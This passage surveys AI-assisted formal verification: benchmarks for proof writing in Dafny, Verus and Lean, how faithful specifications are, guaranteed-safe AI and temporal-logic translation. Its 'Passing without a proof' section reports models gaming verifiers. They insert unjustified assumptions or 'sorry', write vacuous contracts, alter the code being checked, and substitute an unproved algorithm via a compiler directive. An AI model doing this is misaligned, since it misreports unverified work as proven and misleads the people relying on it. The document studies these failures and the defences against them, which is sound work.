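*DafnyBench* (2024) tests whether a model can restore the annotations that help the verifier, which have been removed from 782 Dafny programs. In June 2024 the best result was 68%, by Claude 3 Opus. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test a year later and found that Claude Opus 4.1 solved 89%, and that 96% were solved by at least one of the models tested.

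*AutoVerus* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) drafts a proof for a Rust program, refines it with general tips, then debugs it using Verus's error messages. It solved more than 90% of 150 tasks, over half of them within 30 seconds or three calls to the model. *ExVerus* (2026), which uses counterexamples to repair proofs, solved 101 tasks that AutoVerus could not and failed on 26 that AutoVerus solved.

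In all these tests, the code already existed. Bursuc and colleagues use "vericoding" for the harder task of writing both the code and the proof from a formal specification. They assembled 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, partly by having language models translate them from one language to another. The models usually had five attempts at each task and received error messages between attempts.

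| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

Bursuc and colleagues lead with the figures in the last column. These are fair for a user willing to run nine models on every task, since the checker identifies any answer that works. The middle column better shows what one model can do.

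The comparison between languages is less reliable, because the languages did not have the same set of tasks and some translations changed what the model had to prove. The ranking of the languages also varies between groups of tasks. On 62 tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers, at least one model solved 12.9% in Lean but 4.8% in Verus.

### Why success differs between languages

*AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made a cleaner comparison. Experts wrote matching contracts in all three languages for 77 textbook algorithms, such as insertion into a red-black tree, where a proof must show that the whole tree remains balanced. Each table cell gives the number of solutions the checker accepted, then the number of those that a language model also judged to be honest and to use the requested algorithm. GPT-5.3 Codex had 8 rounds of repair and Gemini 3 Flash had 15.

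| Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 38, then 33 | 11, then 9 | 18, then 9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43, then 31 | 20, then 19 | 7, then 6 |

Models still do best in Dafny when the contracts match. Whether they do better in Verus or Lean depends on the model. Gemini did much better in Verus, while GPT-5.3 Codex did equally well in both after the judge's filter.

Gemini's errors give some idea of the reasons. In Dafny, it fixed its syntax and type errors within a few rounds and spent the rest on the logic of the proof. Dafny's solver fills in many small steps, its integers are unbounded, and the programmer does not have to manage memory. In Verus, syntax and type errors continued through all 15 rounds. The model has to satisfy both Rust's rules and Verus's, and its training data contained little Verus code. In Lean, where proofs have to be much more explicit, the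 model often cited lemmas that do not exist or failed to apply real ones. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that training data is also a problem for Lean, because most of the Lean code that models learn from is mathematics.

Two features of these experiments put Lean in particular at a disadvantage. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that matching the contracts across languages can make them unnatural in Lean. De Moura argued for proof assistants on the grounds that a model can look at the open goals after every step, but Bursuc and colleagues let the model see Lean's response only five times per task. Neither experiment shows what a model can do with unlimited runs of Lean or Verus, and later results without a limit are much better.

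### Real systems and whole repositories

Yang and colleagues turned each of their 849 functions into a separate task, keeping the specification and code but removing the expert's proof. The specifications average 498 lines, compared with 8 to 25 in earlier Verus test sets. Claude Opus 4.5, working in an ordinary coding agent that could run Verus repeatedly, proved 94% of the tasks. The AutoVerus system with the older model o4-mini proved about 20%. Memorisation cannot explain the result, because Opus 4.5 also proved 93% of the tasks from an operating system whose code was not yet public.

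Claude Sonnet 4.5 proved 81% of the tasks with repeated runs of the verifier, but only 3% at the first attempt. Its proofs added a median of 24 lines, compared with 9 for the experts' proofs, because it often spelled out steps that the solver could have filled in automatically.

These tasks still included the experts' lemmas, but without their proofs. For the 460 functions where experts had used lemmas, Yang and colleagues also removed the lemmas, so the model had to decide how to break up the proof. Opus 4.5's success rate fell only from 92% to 87%, but the average cost rose to $52 per function, compared with about $14 on the full set. On the hardest system, a controller for computer clusters, Opus 4.5 proved 41% at $96 each. Few developers would pay that every time they edited a function, though the price of a given level of ability has tended to fall.

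The 100-task subset of VeriSoftBench, a Lean benchmark, no longer distinguishes between the best models. Its tasks come from existing projects on subjects such as compilers and type systems. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, found that Claude Opus 5 solved all 100 in an ordinary coding agent, for $135 in total. Lwin also reports a much larger proof, with 28,600 lines in 233 files, that GPT-6 Astra wrote with strategic guidance from a person.

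Whole repositories remain harder, at least for models from mid-2026. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) converted 43 real software projects into Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total. Agents had 90 minutes per project to write the code and prove every specification. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting proved 87% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8, partly because it was slow to start and did not attempt most of the remaining proofs.

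Agents sometimes did better when they could write the code themselves, because they could replace an algorithm that was hard to verify with a slower, simpler one. In five cases that Ye and colleagues examined, agents proved all 250 specifications this way, but only 201 when they had to use the original code.

One project is a "piggy bank" program that holds money on a blockchain. In all eight combinations of model and task setting, the model proved the same 17 of its 23 specifications and failed on the same 6. The 17 each concern a single call, such as the rule that only the owner can break the bank. The other 6 concern every state the blockchain can reach, or a whole history of its states. To prove those, a model has to find a stronger condition that every call preserves. This is the same problem as finding an inductive invariant for a loop, but for a whole system. Yang and colleagues trace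 many of the failures on the cluster controller to the same difficulty.

### Passing without a proof

All these scores count an accepted file as proof that the original program meets its original specification. The simplest way to get a file accepted without proving this is to assume what needs proving. Most verifiers allow such assumptions because, as *TLA-Verus* (2026) explains, programmers need to state facts about hardware and libraries that lie outside the verified code.

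*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* (2026) gives an example of a model misusing an assumption. A function checks whether every number in a list is below a threshold by looping through the list and returning false if it finds a number that is too large. The proof needed a loop invariant stating that all the numbers seen so far are below the threshold. The model instead added a line after the loop that assumed all the numbers in the list were below it. The function is correct, but Verus would have accepted the final answer even if the loop had done nothing. A line that assumes "false" is even more powerful, because any statement can be proved from it.

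Some of these assumptions are simply unfinished work. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) describes Verus proofs in which the agent made many assumptions that a fact still held after a data structure changed, instead of proving it again. The paper adds a separate step in which the agent writes the missing lemmas.

A grader can reject any assumption in the answer that is not in the task. It should not reject every assumption, since the task may contain legitimate ones. *TLA-Verus* also rejects an "assume" hidden inside a macro (code that generates other code).

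Weak contracts are a subtler problem. A weak contract on an inner function is usually harmless, because a caller that relies on a stronger one will fail to verify, but a top-level function has no caller to expose the weakness. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to rerun an existing pipeline that writes small Python programs by way of Dafny. On one standard test set, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. Dafny proved that these programs terminated and followed the language's own rules, but proved nothing general about what they computed.

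The prompt largely caused this. Its example had no postcondition either, and it listed expected outputs as run-time checks, which Dafny assumes to be true during verification. The high acceptance rate was not evidence that the programs were correct, although most of them probably were, since 92.6% of all samples passed the basic tests.

In their own system, Vempaty and colleagues require at least one postcondition to mention a definition from a separate specification file. In an early audit, about 27% of the components Dafny had accepted failed this requirement. The check is crude because it rejects a good postcondition written out in full and accepts a named condition that is always true. Of the Rust programs that passed it, 11.5% on one test set and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests, possibly because the model had written the wrong specification.

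Training can make weak contracts more common. If a verifier's approval earns a reward, a model that writes "ensures true" can score better than one that attempts a useful contract and fails to prove it. *SpecRL* (2026) therefore gives no reward for such contracts, for added assumptions or for changes to the code. Generated test sets also contain weak contracts. *ExVerus* found trivially true contracts in many tasks from one source, and kept only the 67 tasks that a language model judged sound in a majority of five votes.

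A model may also change the program. In an example from *DafnyPro* (2026), the code sets b to a + 1 before a loop, and the model has to supply the invariants. It wrote that b lies between a and n, which is false when the loop starts if a equals n. It then changed the code to set b to a instead of correcting the invariant, so Dafny checked a different program from the one the user supplied. DafnyPro catches this by comparing the code before and after. Bursuc and colleagues avoid the problem by accepting only the missing pieces from the model and inserting them into the original file.

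That precaution cannot help if the original file is wrong. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful answers and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poorly translated ones. They found no cheating beyond what their automatic checks had caught.

In AlgoVeri, the judge rejected 12 of the 43 Dafny solutions by Gemini 3 Flash that the verifier had accepted, and 9 of the 18 accepted Lean solutions by GPT-5.3 Codex. Some of the rejected solutions used contradictory assumptions or "sorry", and so proved nothing. Others had valid proofs of a simpler algorithm than the one requested, such as a slower version of a data structure, which the verifier accepted because the contract did not mention speed.

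Lean can list every axiom behind a theorem, which makes assumptions easier to find. Ye and colleagues accept only the three standard axioms, which ruled out 368 results, about 1.7% of the total. Most of these used native_decide, a command that settles a question by running compiled code and so bypasses the kernel. The claims may well be true. In one project, GPT-5.5 used the command to show that converting each of 58 values to a character and back returns the same value. Ye and colleagues count 14% of GPT-5.5's unproved specifications as cheating, but many of these are probably honest shortcuts of this kind.

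Lwin's results are similar. Claude Opus 5 solved all 100 VeriSoftBench tasks by the benchmark's rules, but only 89 under a strict limit on axioms. Some of the extra axioms came from lemmas already in the projects. With Lwin's framework, which adds search tools and a separate reviewing agent, the number solved under the strict limit rose to 96, so at least 7 of the 11 failures were avoidable.

An agent can also cheat without an extra axiom, for example by redefining "at most" for a type of number so that every comparison is true. Any specification that relies on "at most" then becomes trivial. Ye and colleagues therefore screen new definitions with fixed rules and a language model. Lwin's framework rejects any new name that changes the meaning of the target theorem. For example, redefining "greatest element" as "element" would leave the theorem's text unchanged but remove most of its content.

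Ye and colleagues encountered the most elaborate case while developing their benchmark. The agent had to write a function that finds the cost of the shortest path through a network, and prove it correct. It defined the function as "the cost of a shortest path, if there is one", without giving any method for finding it. Lean permits such definitions in mathematics, and this one made the correctness theorems true by definition. The agent also added an instruction for Lean's compiler to run an ordinary shortest-path algorithm instead, about which it had proved nothing. The output matched the reference program's on all 20,440 networks they tried, so testing would not have exposed the substitution. The benchmark now rejects any submission that uses this compiler instruction in the code the agent is asked to write.

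## Whether a program specification says what was meant

The proofs of whole programs described above start from a specification that somebody supplies. A language model can also write the specification, from an English description, documentation or existing code. The verifier helps much less here, because it cannot check whether a specification describes the intended behaviour.

### Contracts that are too weak or too strong

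A contract permits a pair (x, y) of an input and an output if x fails the precondition or y satisfies the postcondition, because it guarantees nothing about inputs outside its precondition. *SpecRL* tests contracts with this formula. Let S be the set of pairs that the contract permits and I the set that its author would accept. A program meets the contract if every pair it produces is in S, and it does what the author wanted if every pair is in I.

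A contract is sound if S ⊆ I, meaning that everything it permits is acceptable. An unsound contract is too weak, so a verifier may accept a program that does something wrong. A contract is complete if I ⊆ S, meaning that it permits everything acceptable. An incomplete contract is too strong, so a correct program may fail to verify. A contract is faithful if it is both sound and complete, so that S = I.

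A program meant to sort a list should return [1, 2, 2] for the input [2, 1, 2]. The table shows which outputs five contracts permit for this input.

| Contract | [1, 2, 2] (right) | Empty list (wrong) | [1, 2] (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output is in order | permits | permits | permits |
| The output is in order and contains the same values as the input | permits | forbids | permits |
| The output is strictly increasing and a rearrangement of the input | forbids | forbids | forbids |
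| The output is in order and a rearrangement of the input | permits | forbids | forbids |
| As in the row above, but with the precondition that the input's length is below 0 | permits | permits | permits |

Only the fourth contract is faithful. The first is complete but unsound. An empty list has no two elements out of order, so a program that always returns an empty list meets this contract. The second still accepts a program that drops repeated values. The third is too strong. No output can satisfy it when the input contains a repeated value, so a correct sorting program would fail to verify.

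The last contract is vacuous, like the precondition d < d for Spread. No list has a length below 0, so S contains every possible pair.

Less extreme preconditions cause problems that are harder to notice. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of finding the first position of a number in a sorted array, with −1 as the answer if the number is absent. A precondition that requires a strictly increasing array excludes arrays with repeats, so a program could return the position of the wrong copy of a repeated number and still verify. If the precondition instead omits the assumption that the array is sorted, a correct binary search fails to verify, because the contract also requires right answers on unsorted arrays.

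Papers use "sound" and "complete" differently. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) reverses the meanings given above, so it calls a specification complete if it rejects incorrect programs. Agarwal and colleagues use the meanings above for postconditions but reverse them for preconditions. "Too weak" and "too strong" are less ambiguous, and a single contract can be both.

### Tests, mutants and reference specifications

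As Lahiri points out, the user's intent exists only in the user's head, so nobody can calculate whether a specification matches it. Researchers have to sample the intent or use something formal in its place.

The easiest sample to get is a set of tests, each with an input and its right output. If the contract forbids one of these pairs, it is too strong. Right outputs cannot show that a contract is too weak, so researchers also need wrong ones, which they usually get by introducing an error deliberately. They might replace < with ≤ in a correct program, or add 1 to its answer, and check whether the contract rejects the result. The altered version is called a mutant, and a contract that rejects it is said to "kill" it.

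Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues used both kinds of evidence in an early study, *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023). Their task, nl2postcond, was to turn programmers' comments into postconditions that a computer can check while the program runs. A good postcondition had to hold on valid tests and reject buggy behaviour. The models' postconditions caught 64 bugs from the history of large Java projects, which was encouraging for models of that time, although a run-time check covers only the runs that happen.

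*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) notes that killing a mutant shows only that the contract rejects at least one wrong output. For a sorting program, the contract "the output is in order" kills a mutant that returns its input unchanged, given any unsorted list, but still accepts a program that always returns the empty list. The choice of mutants therefore matters a great deal. Lahiri wants them to resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make. *SpecRL* has a language model propose plausible wrong outputs, such as answers that are off by one.

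*VerusEval* (2026) gives a contract credit for rejecting a wrong output only if the contract accepts the input. Without this rule, a contract could score well by excluding valid inputs, even though it would guarantee nothing about them.

An expert can write a reference specification by hand, and a proof that the model's contract is equivalent to it covers all inputs at once. This method replaces the intended meaning with one expert's formal version of it, so any mistake in the reference also affects the scoring. A description with two reasonable readings causes a similar problem, because the model may formalise one and the expert the other.

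A failed proof is also weak evidence against a specification. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) examined cases in which Gemini 3 Pro Preview could not prove that test cases satisfied a valid specification in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. In one, the model's script tried to prove three goals in turn, but Rocq had already dealt with two of them automatically, so the script failed.

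### VERINA and CLEVER

Two Lean benchmarks from May 2025 use these methods. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) contains 189 programming tasks, each with a description, a program, a reference specification and tests. The typical task has 5 correct input-output pairs and 12 cases with an invalid input or a wrong output. In one task, the program removes the element at position k of an array. Positions start from 0, so k must be less than the array's size. With a five-element array, the test with k = 4 exposes a precondition of k < size − 1, which wrongly excludes the last element. The test with k = 5 exposes a precondition of k < size + 1, which allows an invalid position.

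VERINA's evaluator first has a language model try to prove each inclusion between the new specification and the reference. If this fails, it uses the tests, which can refute an inclusion but otherwise show only that it might hold. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports that the proof attempt rarely determines whether an inclusion holds, so most of VERINA's scores depend on tests.

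The best model in 2025, OpenAI's o3, wrote a sound and complete specification for 52.3% of the tasks in one attempt. It wrote correct code for 72.6%, so writing specifications was harder for it than writing code. It got both right for 41.2%. Showing the models the reference code made little difference to the quality of their specifications and sometimes lowered it.

In *CLEVER*, Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025) accept only proofs as evidence that a model's specifications and programs are correct. They took 161 problems from HumanEval, a standard set of short Python exercises. For each problem, the model reads the English description, writes a Lean specification, and proves it equivalent to a reference specification that it did not see while writing. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference. They wrote the references in a form that Lean cannot run, so that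 a model could not copy the specification into the program. With ten minutes per problem, the best systems completed 1 of the 161.

Sosso and colleagues ran CLEVER again with coding agents in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 59 problems under the benchmark's own rules. Newer models and more time account for much of the improvement, but Sosso and colleagues also found that flaws in the benchmark had limited the models' results. The agents reported errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all of these findings.

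Fifteen of the faulty references contain "P and Q" where their writers needed "if P, then Q". Let P be "the input is valid" and Q be "the output is right". When the input is invalid, "if P, then Q" is true and "P and Q" is false whatever the program returns, so no program can meet a specification that requires "P and Q" on every input. Another twelve contain mistakes about the order in which Lean applies its operators. People wrote these references and reviewed one another's, spending an average of 25 minutes writing each one and another 15 reviewing it. Kleppmann is surely right that a specification takes less time to write than a proof, but an error rate of about half on short exercises suggests that a correct specification takes longer to write than it seems.

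Proof attempts exposed only about half of these errors. For 34 of the faulty problems, Claude produced a program and a valid proof that it met the faulty specification. This happened more often when the error made the specification weaker.

A model can pass CLEVER's equivalence test vacuously. It has to prove that any program meeting its specification on every input also meets the reference specification on every input, and vice versa. If no program can meet either specification, both statements are trivially true, however different the specifications are. Claude proved two such equivalences. Comparing the specifications on each input separately would prevent this.

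For another 13 problems, the reference was sound but the models never matched it, because the description had more than one defensible reading. These readings mostly differed over what should happen at the edge of the valid inputs. Sosso and colleagues had Claude write out up to four readings for each of 105 problems. Only 15 of the 290 resulting specifications matched the reference.

The agents do far better when their specifications don't have to match the reference. Claude's specifications were valid readings for 159 of the 161 problems, and using them it completed the whole task for 151 of the 157 feasible problems. However, the agents themselves judged which readings were valid, and Sosso and colleagues inspected those judgements instead of making their own.

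Models are not very reliable judges of specifications. On 581 harder tasks from Codeforces, a site for programming competitions, Agarwal and colleagues found that a language model acting as judge missed 26% of the failures that tests caught. Their method compiles each Verus specification into a program that can run on concrete cases, including "hacks", which are inputs that competitors devised to break one another's solutions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the tasks. Other leading models managed between 51.1% and 57.8%, often failing on problems for which they could write correct code. Measured success fell steadily as Agarwal and colleagues added tests, so Gemini's true rate of faithful specifications is probably somewhat below 77.8%.

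Some researchers look for errors by having a model formalise the same text more than once. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) compares specifications that two agents derive independently, and *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* compares versions in different formal languages. A disagreement can reveal that the description is ambiguous, but someone still has to ask the user which reading is right. Two models trained on similar text may misread a sentence in the same way, which weakens agreement as evidence that a specification is correct.

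### Specifications inferred from faulty code

Much existing software has no written specification. A model can derive one from the code, but if the code is wrong, the model may record the fault as the intended behaviour. Suppose a sorting program drops repeated values by mistake. A model that reads the code could write that the output is strictly increasing and contains the same set of values as the input. The program meets this contract, so the verifier accepts it. The contract is both too weak and too strong, since for the input [2, 1, 2] it permits [1, 2] and forbids the correct output, [1, 2, 2].

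Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested whether models write specifications that match the stated requirements. They used 1,403 C programs submitted to programming contests, 903 of which gave wrong answers. GPT-5.5 and two other models received each program and its problem description, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote contracts for Frama-C to check. A faulty program should fail verification against a faithful contract. Some faulty programs passed, either because the contract was too weak to expose the fault or because the model, misled by the code, had described what the program did instead of what the problem required.

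The usual generate-and-check loop makes it more likely that a specification describes a program's faults instead of its intended behaviour. AutoSpec, for example, discards annotations that the verifier cannot prove. If the program is faulty, AutoSpec discards the postcondition that states the intended behaviour and keeps one that describes the fault. Wang and colleagues therefore switched off AutoSpec's refinement step for their comparison.

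They also designed a workflow in which the model works out the contract from the description alone before seeing the code. A second model decides when to stop, and may accept a contract that fails verification. This did not fully solve the problem either. HoarePrompt, a method that reasons about a program's states in ordinary English without proving anything, was better at predicting whether a program met its description. The comparison puts the formal method at a slight disadvantage because it counts every failed verification as a bug report, even when the cause is a missing loop invariant. But a developer who got the same failure message would also have to work out the cause.

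Models can make the opposite mistake and pay too little attention to the code. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) give an example in *The proof is in the spec*, a post for a company that sells verification. Claude had to specify how the database Etcd implements Raft, a well-known protocol for keeping copies of data consistent. It returned essentially the specification from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading models on the same benchmark, the specifications scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the real code.

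### Outside the lean-zip proof

The main theorem about lean-zip, the Lean version of zlib, is that decompression undoes compression. Claude fixed the theorem's size limit at one gigabyte, but in a later form, shown in Lean's slides from June 2026, the caller chooses the limit. The theorem is useful in practice. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes AI agents that repeatedly rewrote the code to make it faster, with Lean rechecking the proof after each change. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 megabytes of files in 4.57 seconds, while a Rust version took 5.77 seconds, though other libraries were faster than lean-zip.

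The theorem covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, but an attacker can send any file. The programmer behind kirancodes.me had a Claude agent attack the library for a weekend, after removing all the theorems and documentation in case knowing that the code was verified made the agent give up. Besides the crash in the unverified archive reader, the agent found a more serious fault in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on to manage memory.

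The fault is in a function that reserves memory for an array. For an array of n bytes, the function adds 24 bytes for bookkeeping. On a 64-bit computer, this arithmetic starts again from 0 at 2⁶⁴, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is 23 and the runtime reserves only about 23 bytes. The program can then write past the end of the reserved space, which is a well-known way for attackers to take over a program. A 156-byte ZIP file triggered the fault because it gave the size of its contents as 2⁶⁴ − 1 and the archive reader used that figure without checking it. Lean's release notes (2026) list a fix on 14 April, which turns such overflows into an out-of-memory error.

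None of this contradicts the theorem. Lean's kernel had checked a statement about mathematical functions on arrays of bytes. The runtime helps turn those functions into a working program, and the proof assumes that it does so correctly. A better specification of lean-zip would not have exposed the fault, because the runtime would need its own proof.

### Company policies as logic

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a product, Automated Reasoning checks, that applies the same approach to ordinary business rules. A company turns its written rules into logic and uses them to check a chatbot's answers. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (AWS, 2024) describes the translated rules as specifications that experts in fields such as human resources can build. If an employee asks about parental leave, the service can check whether the chatbot's answer follows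 from the rules or contradicts them, and explain why.

The check is only as reliable as the translation of the rules into logic. Suppose a handbook grants leave after twelve months of service, but the formal rule requires more than twelve. If a chatbot correctly tells someone with exactly twelve months that they qualify, the check will reject the answer, with a valid proof from the mistranslated rule. The answer also has to be translated into logic, which can introduce another error.

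AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". This is the vendor's own figure, and "up to" makes it a best case. It also measures how well the system detects correct responses, whereas a company worried about false statements will care more about how many incorrect ones get through. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) warns that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy. It introduces tools to help customers improve the policy, including one that works from tests they have written in ordinary language.

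### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed a far more ambitious use of specifications in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They would base the safety of powerful AI systems on three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. The proof might be absolute or put an upper limit on the probability of harm.

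Such a proof shows that the system will stay within the specification if the world behaves like the model. Critics object that nobody has proved that the world does behave like the model, or that the specification covers everything people would regard as harm. Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols and not to physical things, and that no existing model of human biology, for example, is detailed enough to prove that an AI system could not cause serious harm through it. The lean-zip case is a mild version of this problem. The proof depended on a false assumption about memory allocation, even though the "world" was only a computer running well-understood software.

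Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the guarantee is relative to the model and the specification, but argue that neither has to be perfect. A world model can leave uncertain quantities open, so that the proof covers every value they might take, and a specification for a particular task can rule out harmful outcomes without describing everything people value. They also argue that writing the assumptions down lets others inspect and challenge them, whereas testing relies on similar assumptions without stating them.

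This reply is convincing for systems with a narrow task in a well-understood setting, such as a power grid controller, but much less so for a general-purpose AI system that talks to people and writes software. A world model that included everything people might do in response would probably include some disasters too, and the verifier could then prove very little. Leaving those possibilities out would make the proof easier because it would have fewer cases to cover, as with a narrower precondition.

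## Temporal logic and the translation of requirements

Traffic lights, operating systems and warehouse robots are meant to run indefinitely, so postconditions alone cannot describe what they must do. Their requirements also concern order and repetition, for example that every request eventually gets an answer. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced to program verification in 1977, can express such requirements.

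Language models can help by looking for a run that satisfies a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) or by translating an English requirement into LTL. A program can check whether the run satisfies the formula, but not whether the translation preserves the requirement's meaning.

### Formulas about time

An LTL formula combines atomic propositions with logical and temporal operators. An atomic proposition is a basic statement, such as "a request arrives", that is true or false at each moment. A trace is an infinite sequence of moments, numbered from 0, together with the propositions true at each. *Teaching Temporal Logics to Neural Networks* (Hahn, Kreber and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard truth conditions, which amount to the following.

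| Formula | Name | True at moment n if |
|---|---|---|
| X A | next | A is true at moment n + 1 |
| G A | always ("globally") | A is true at n and at every later moment |
| F A | eventually ("finally") | A is true at n or at some later moment |
| A U B | until | B is true at some moment m, which is n or later, and A is true at every moment from n up to but not including m |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at moment 0. The formula F A is short for "true U A", and G A is short for ¬F ¬A, meaning that A never fails.

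The requirement "every request is eventually granted" becomes G(request → F grant). The arrow means "if, then", so the part in brackets is automatically true at any moment without a request.

| Moment | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trace | request | – | grant | request | – | grant | the same three moments repeat |
| Second trace | request | grant | request | – | – | – | nothing more happens |

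The first trace satisfies the formula, because a grant follows each request two moments later. The second does not, because it has a request at moment 2 but no grant then or later. The grant at moment 1 does not count, since it comes before that request. "F grant" is therefore false at moment 2, which makes the implication false at moment 2 and "always" false at moment 0.

Someone watching the second system could never be sure that it had broken the requirement, since the grant might still arrive. A model checker can prove the violation, and its counterexample is a finite beginning followed by a loop that repeats forever.

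### One sentence, several formulas

English often leaves open what a formula has to settle. Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGUARD*, point out that "every request is followed by a grant" has at least three readings:

- The grant comes at the same moment: G(request → grant).
- The grant comes at the next moment: G(request → X grant).
- The grant comes at some later moment: G(request → X F grant).

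None of these is the formula above, which also accepts a grant at the moment of the request.

"Until" is harder to translate. If "the alarm sounds until someone resets it" is written as "alarm U reset", the formula requires that a reset eventually happens, so a trace on which the alarm sounds forever violates it. A second operator, weak until, drops this requirement. "Alarm W reset" is true if "alarm U reset" is true or if the alarm sounds forever. The weak reading is probably the right one here, because an alarm cannot make anybody reset it. But someone who tells a robot to stay out of the car park until it reaches the house may well expect it to reach the house.

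Even experts' catalogues of standard patterns differ on whether to use the strong or the weak operator. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) uses the strong operator for "avoid this until that", while a widely used 1999 catalogue uses the weak one in the corresponding pattern.

### Whether a transformer can learn what formulas mean

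A model that translates requirements should capture what its formulas mean. To test whether a transformer could learn this from examples, Hahn and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to take a formula and generate a trace that satisfies it.

To make the training data, Hahn and colleagues took 55 patterns that are common in verification and joined random selections of them with "and". A classical tool called Spot then found one satisfying trace for each formula by building an automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula and reading off one of them. In a day, 20 processors produced about 1.66 million pairs of formulas and traces, and they kept a tenth of the pairs for testing.

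Most formulas have many satisfying traces, but the training data included only one for each. Hahn and colleagues' best model reproduced Spot's trace for 69.1% of the test formulas and gave a correct trace for 96.8%.

In one of their examples, Spot and the transformer give different traces for the formula (b U a) ∧ (a U ¬a). In Spot's trace, a is false and b is true at the start, and a becomes true at moment 1. In the transformer's trace, a is true at the start and becomes false at moment 1. This satisfies "b U a" immediately, since a is already true, and "a U ¬a" one moment later. The transformer's trace is also more general because it leaves b open.

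Checking a trace is much easier than finding one, so Hahn and colleagues could also grade answers to formulas that Spot had failed to solve. They collected 5,704 formulas that Spot had not solved within a minute, some twice as long as any in the training data. The transformer solved 83% of these, taking 15 seconds on average on one processor. Hahn and colleagues acknowledge that this does not make it a better solver than Spot in general. Spot scores zero on these formulas because they were selected from its failures, and the same was true of UAutomizer on the programs selected to test LEMUR.

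Success on formulas longer than those in the training data depended on how the network represented each token's position. The standard method numbers the tokens from left to right, while the alternative describes each token by its route from the formula's main operator. With the alternative, a model trained on random formulas of up to 35 symbols solved 92.2% of formulas with 35 to 50 symbols. Accuracy was significantly lower with the standard method.

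Hahn and colleagues conclude that their models learned the meaning of LTL and not just how to imitate Spot. The gap between 69.1% and 96.8% supports this, but other results suggest that the learning was incomplete. A model trained on random formulas solved only 24.7% of the pattern formulas, and one trained on patterns solved 38.5% of the random ones. Almost none of these answers matched Spot's, so the models were not copying it, but a model that had fully learned the operators would not lose most of its accuracy when they appeared in unfamiliar combinations.

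The models also failed on a short formula that requires a to stay true until each of the four combinations of b and c has occurred. One model's trace contained only two of the combinations, "both true" and "both false".

Hahn and colleagues suggest asking the transformer for several traces, checking them, and running the classical solver if none satisfies the formula. The solver is still necessary because a transformer that only proposes traces cannot show that no trace satisfies a formula.

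### Names that should not matter

The names of propositions have no meaning in LTL, so swapping a and b throughout a formula should swap them in the answer and change nothing else. In *Names Don't Matter*, Işık and Li (2026) found that an ordinary transformer can depend heavily on the names. They renamed the propositions in training data built from Hahn and colleagues' random formulas, so that the propositions always first appeared in the trace in the same order. The logic of the formulas was unchanged, but accuracy on the ordinary test set fell from 98.2% to 34.1%.

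Their remedy is a transformer that processes the formula once for each proposition, each time labelling that proposition "this one" and all the others "another one". These parallel versions share weights and exchange information through averages. Renaming the propositions only changes the order of the versions, which leaves the averages unchanged, so the model is certain to give a renamed formula the correspondingly renamed answer. Trained on the renamed data, it solved 98.2% of the test set.

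A simpler method, shuffling the names while training an ordinary transformer, reached 98.0%. The new design had a clearer lead with a tenth of the training data, at 93.5% compared with 89.5%. It needs a lot of computation when there are many names, and Işık and Li tested it with at most ten.

The general-purpose model GPT-5.2, given the same task with four worked examples in the prompt, found a correct trace for 86.8% of the formulas. Renaming the propositions often changed its answer, but that does not necessarily mean it made more mistakes. On a similar task without temporal operators, it was right 99.7% of the time, even though nearly every renaming of a formula with five propositions produced a different answer.

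### The steps from English to LTL

Systems that translate English into LTL usually split the work into steps. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) defines four. The input might be an instruction to a warehouse robot, such as "Always either wait or look for the glass for alcoholic drinks."

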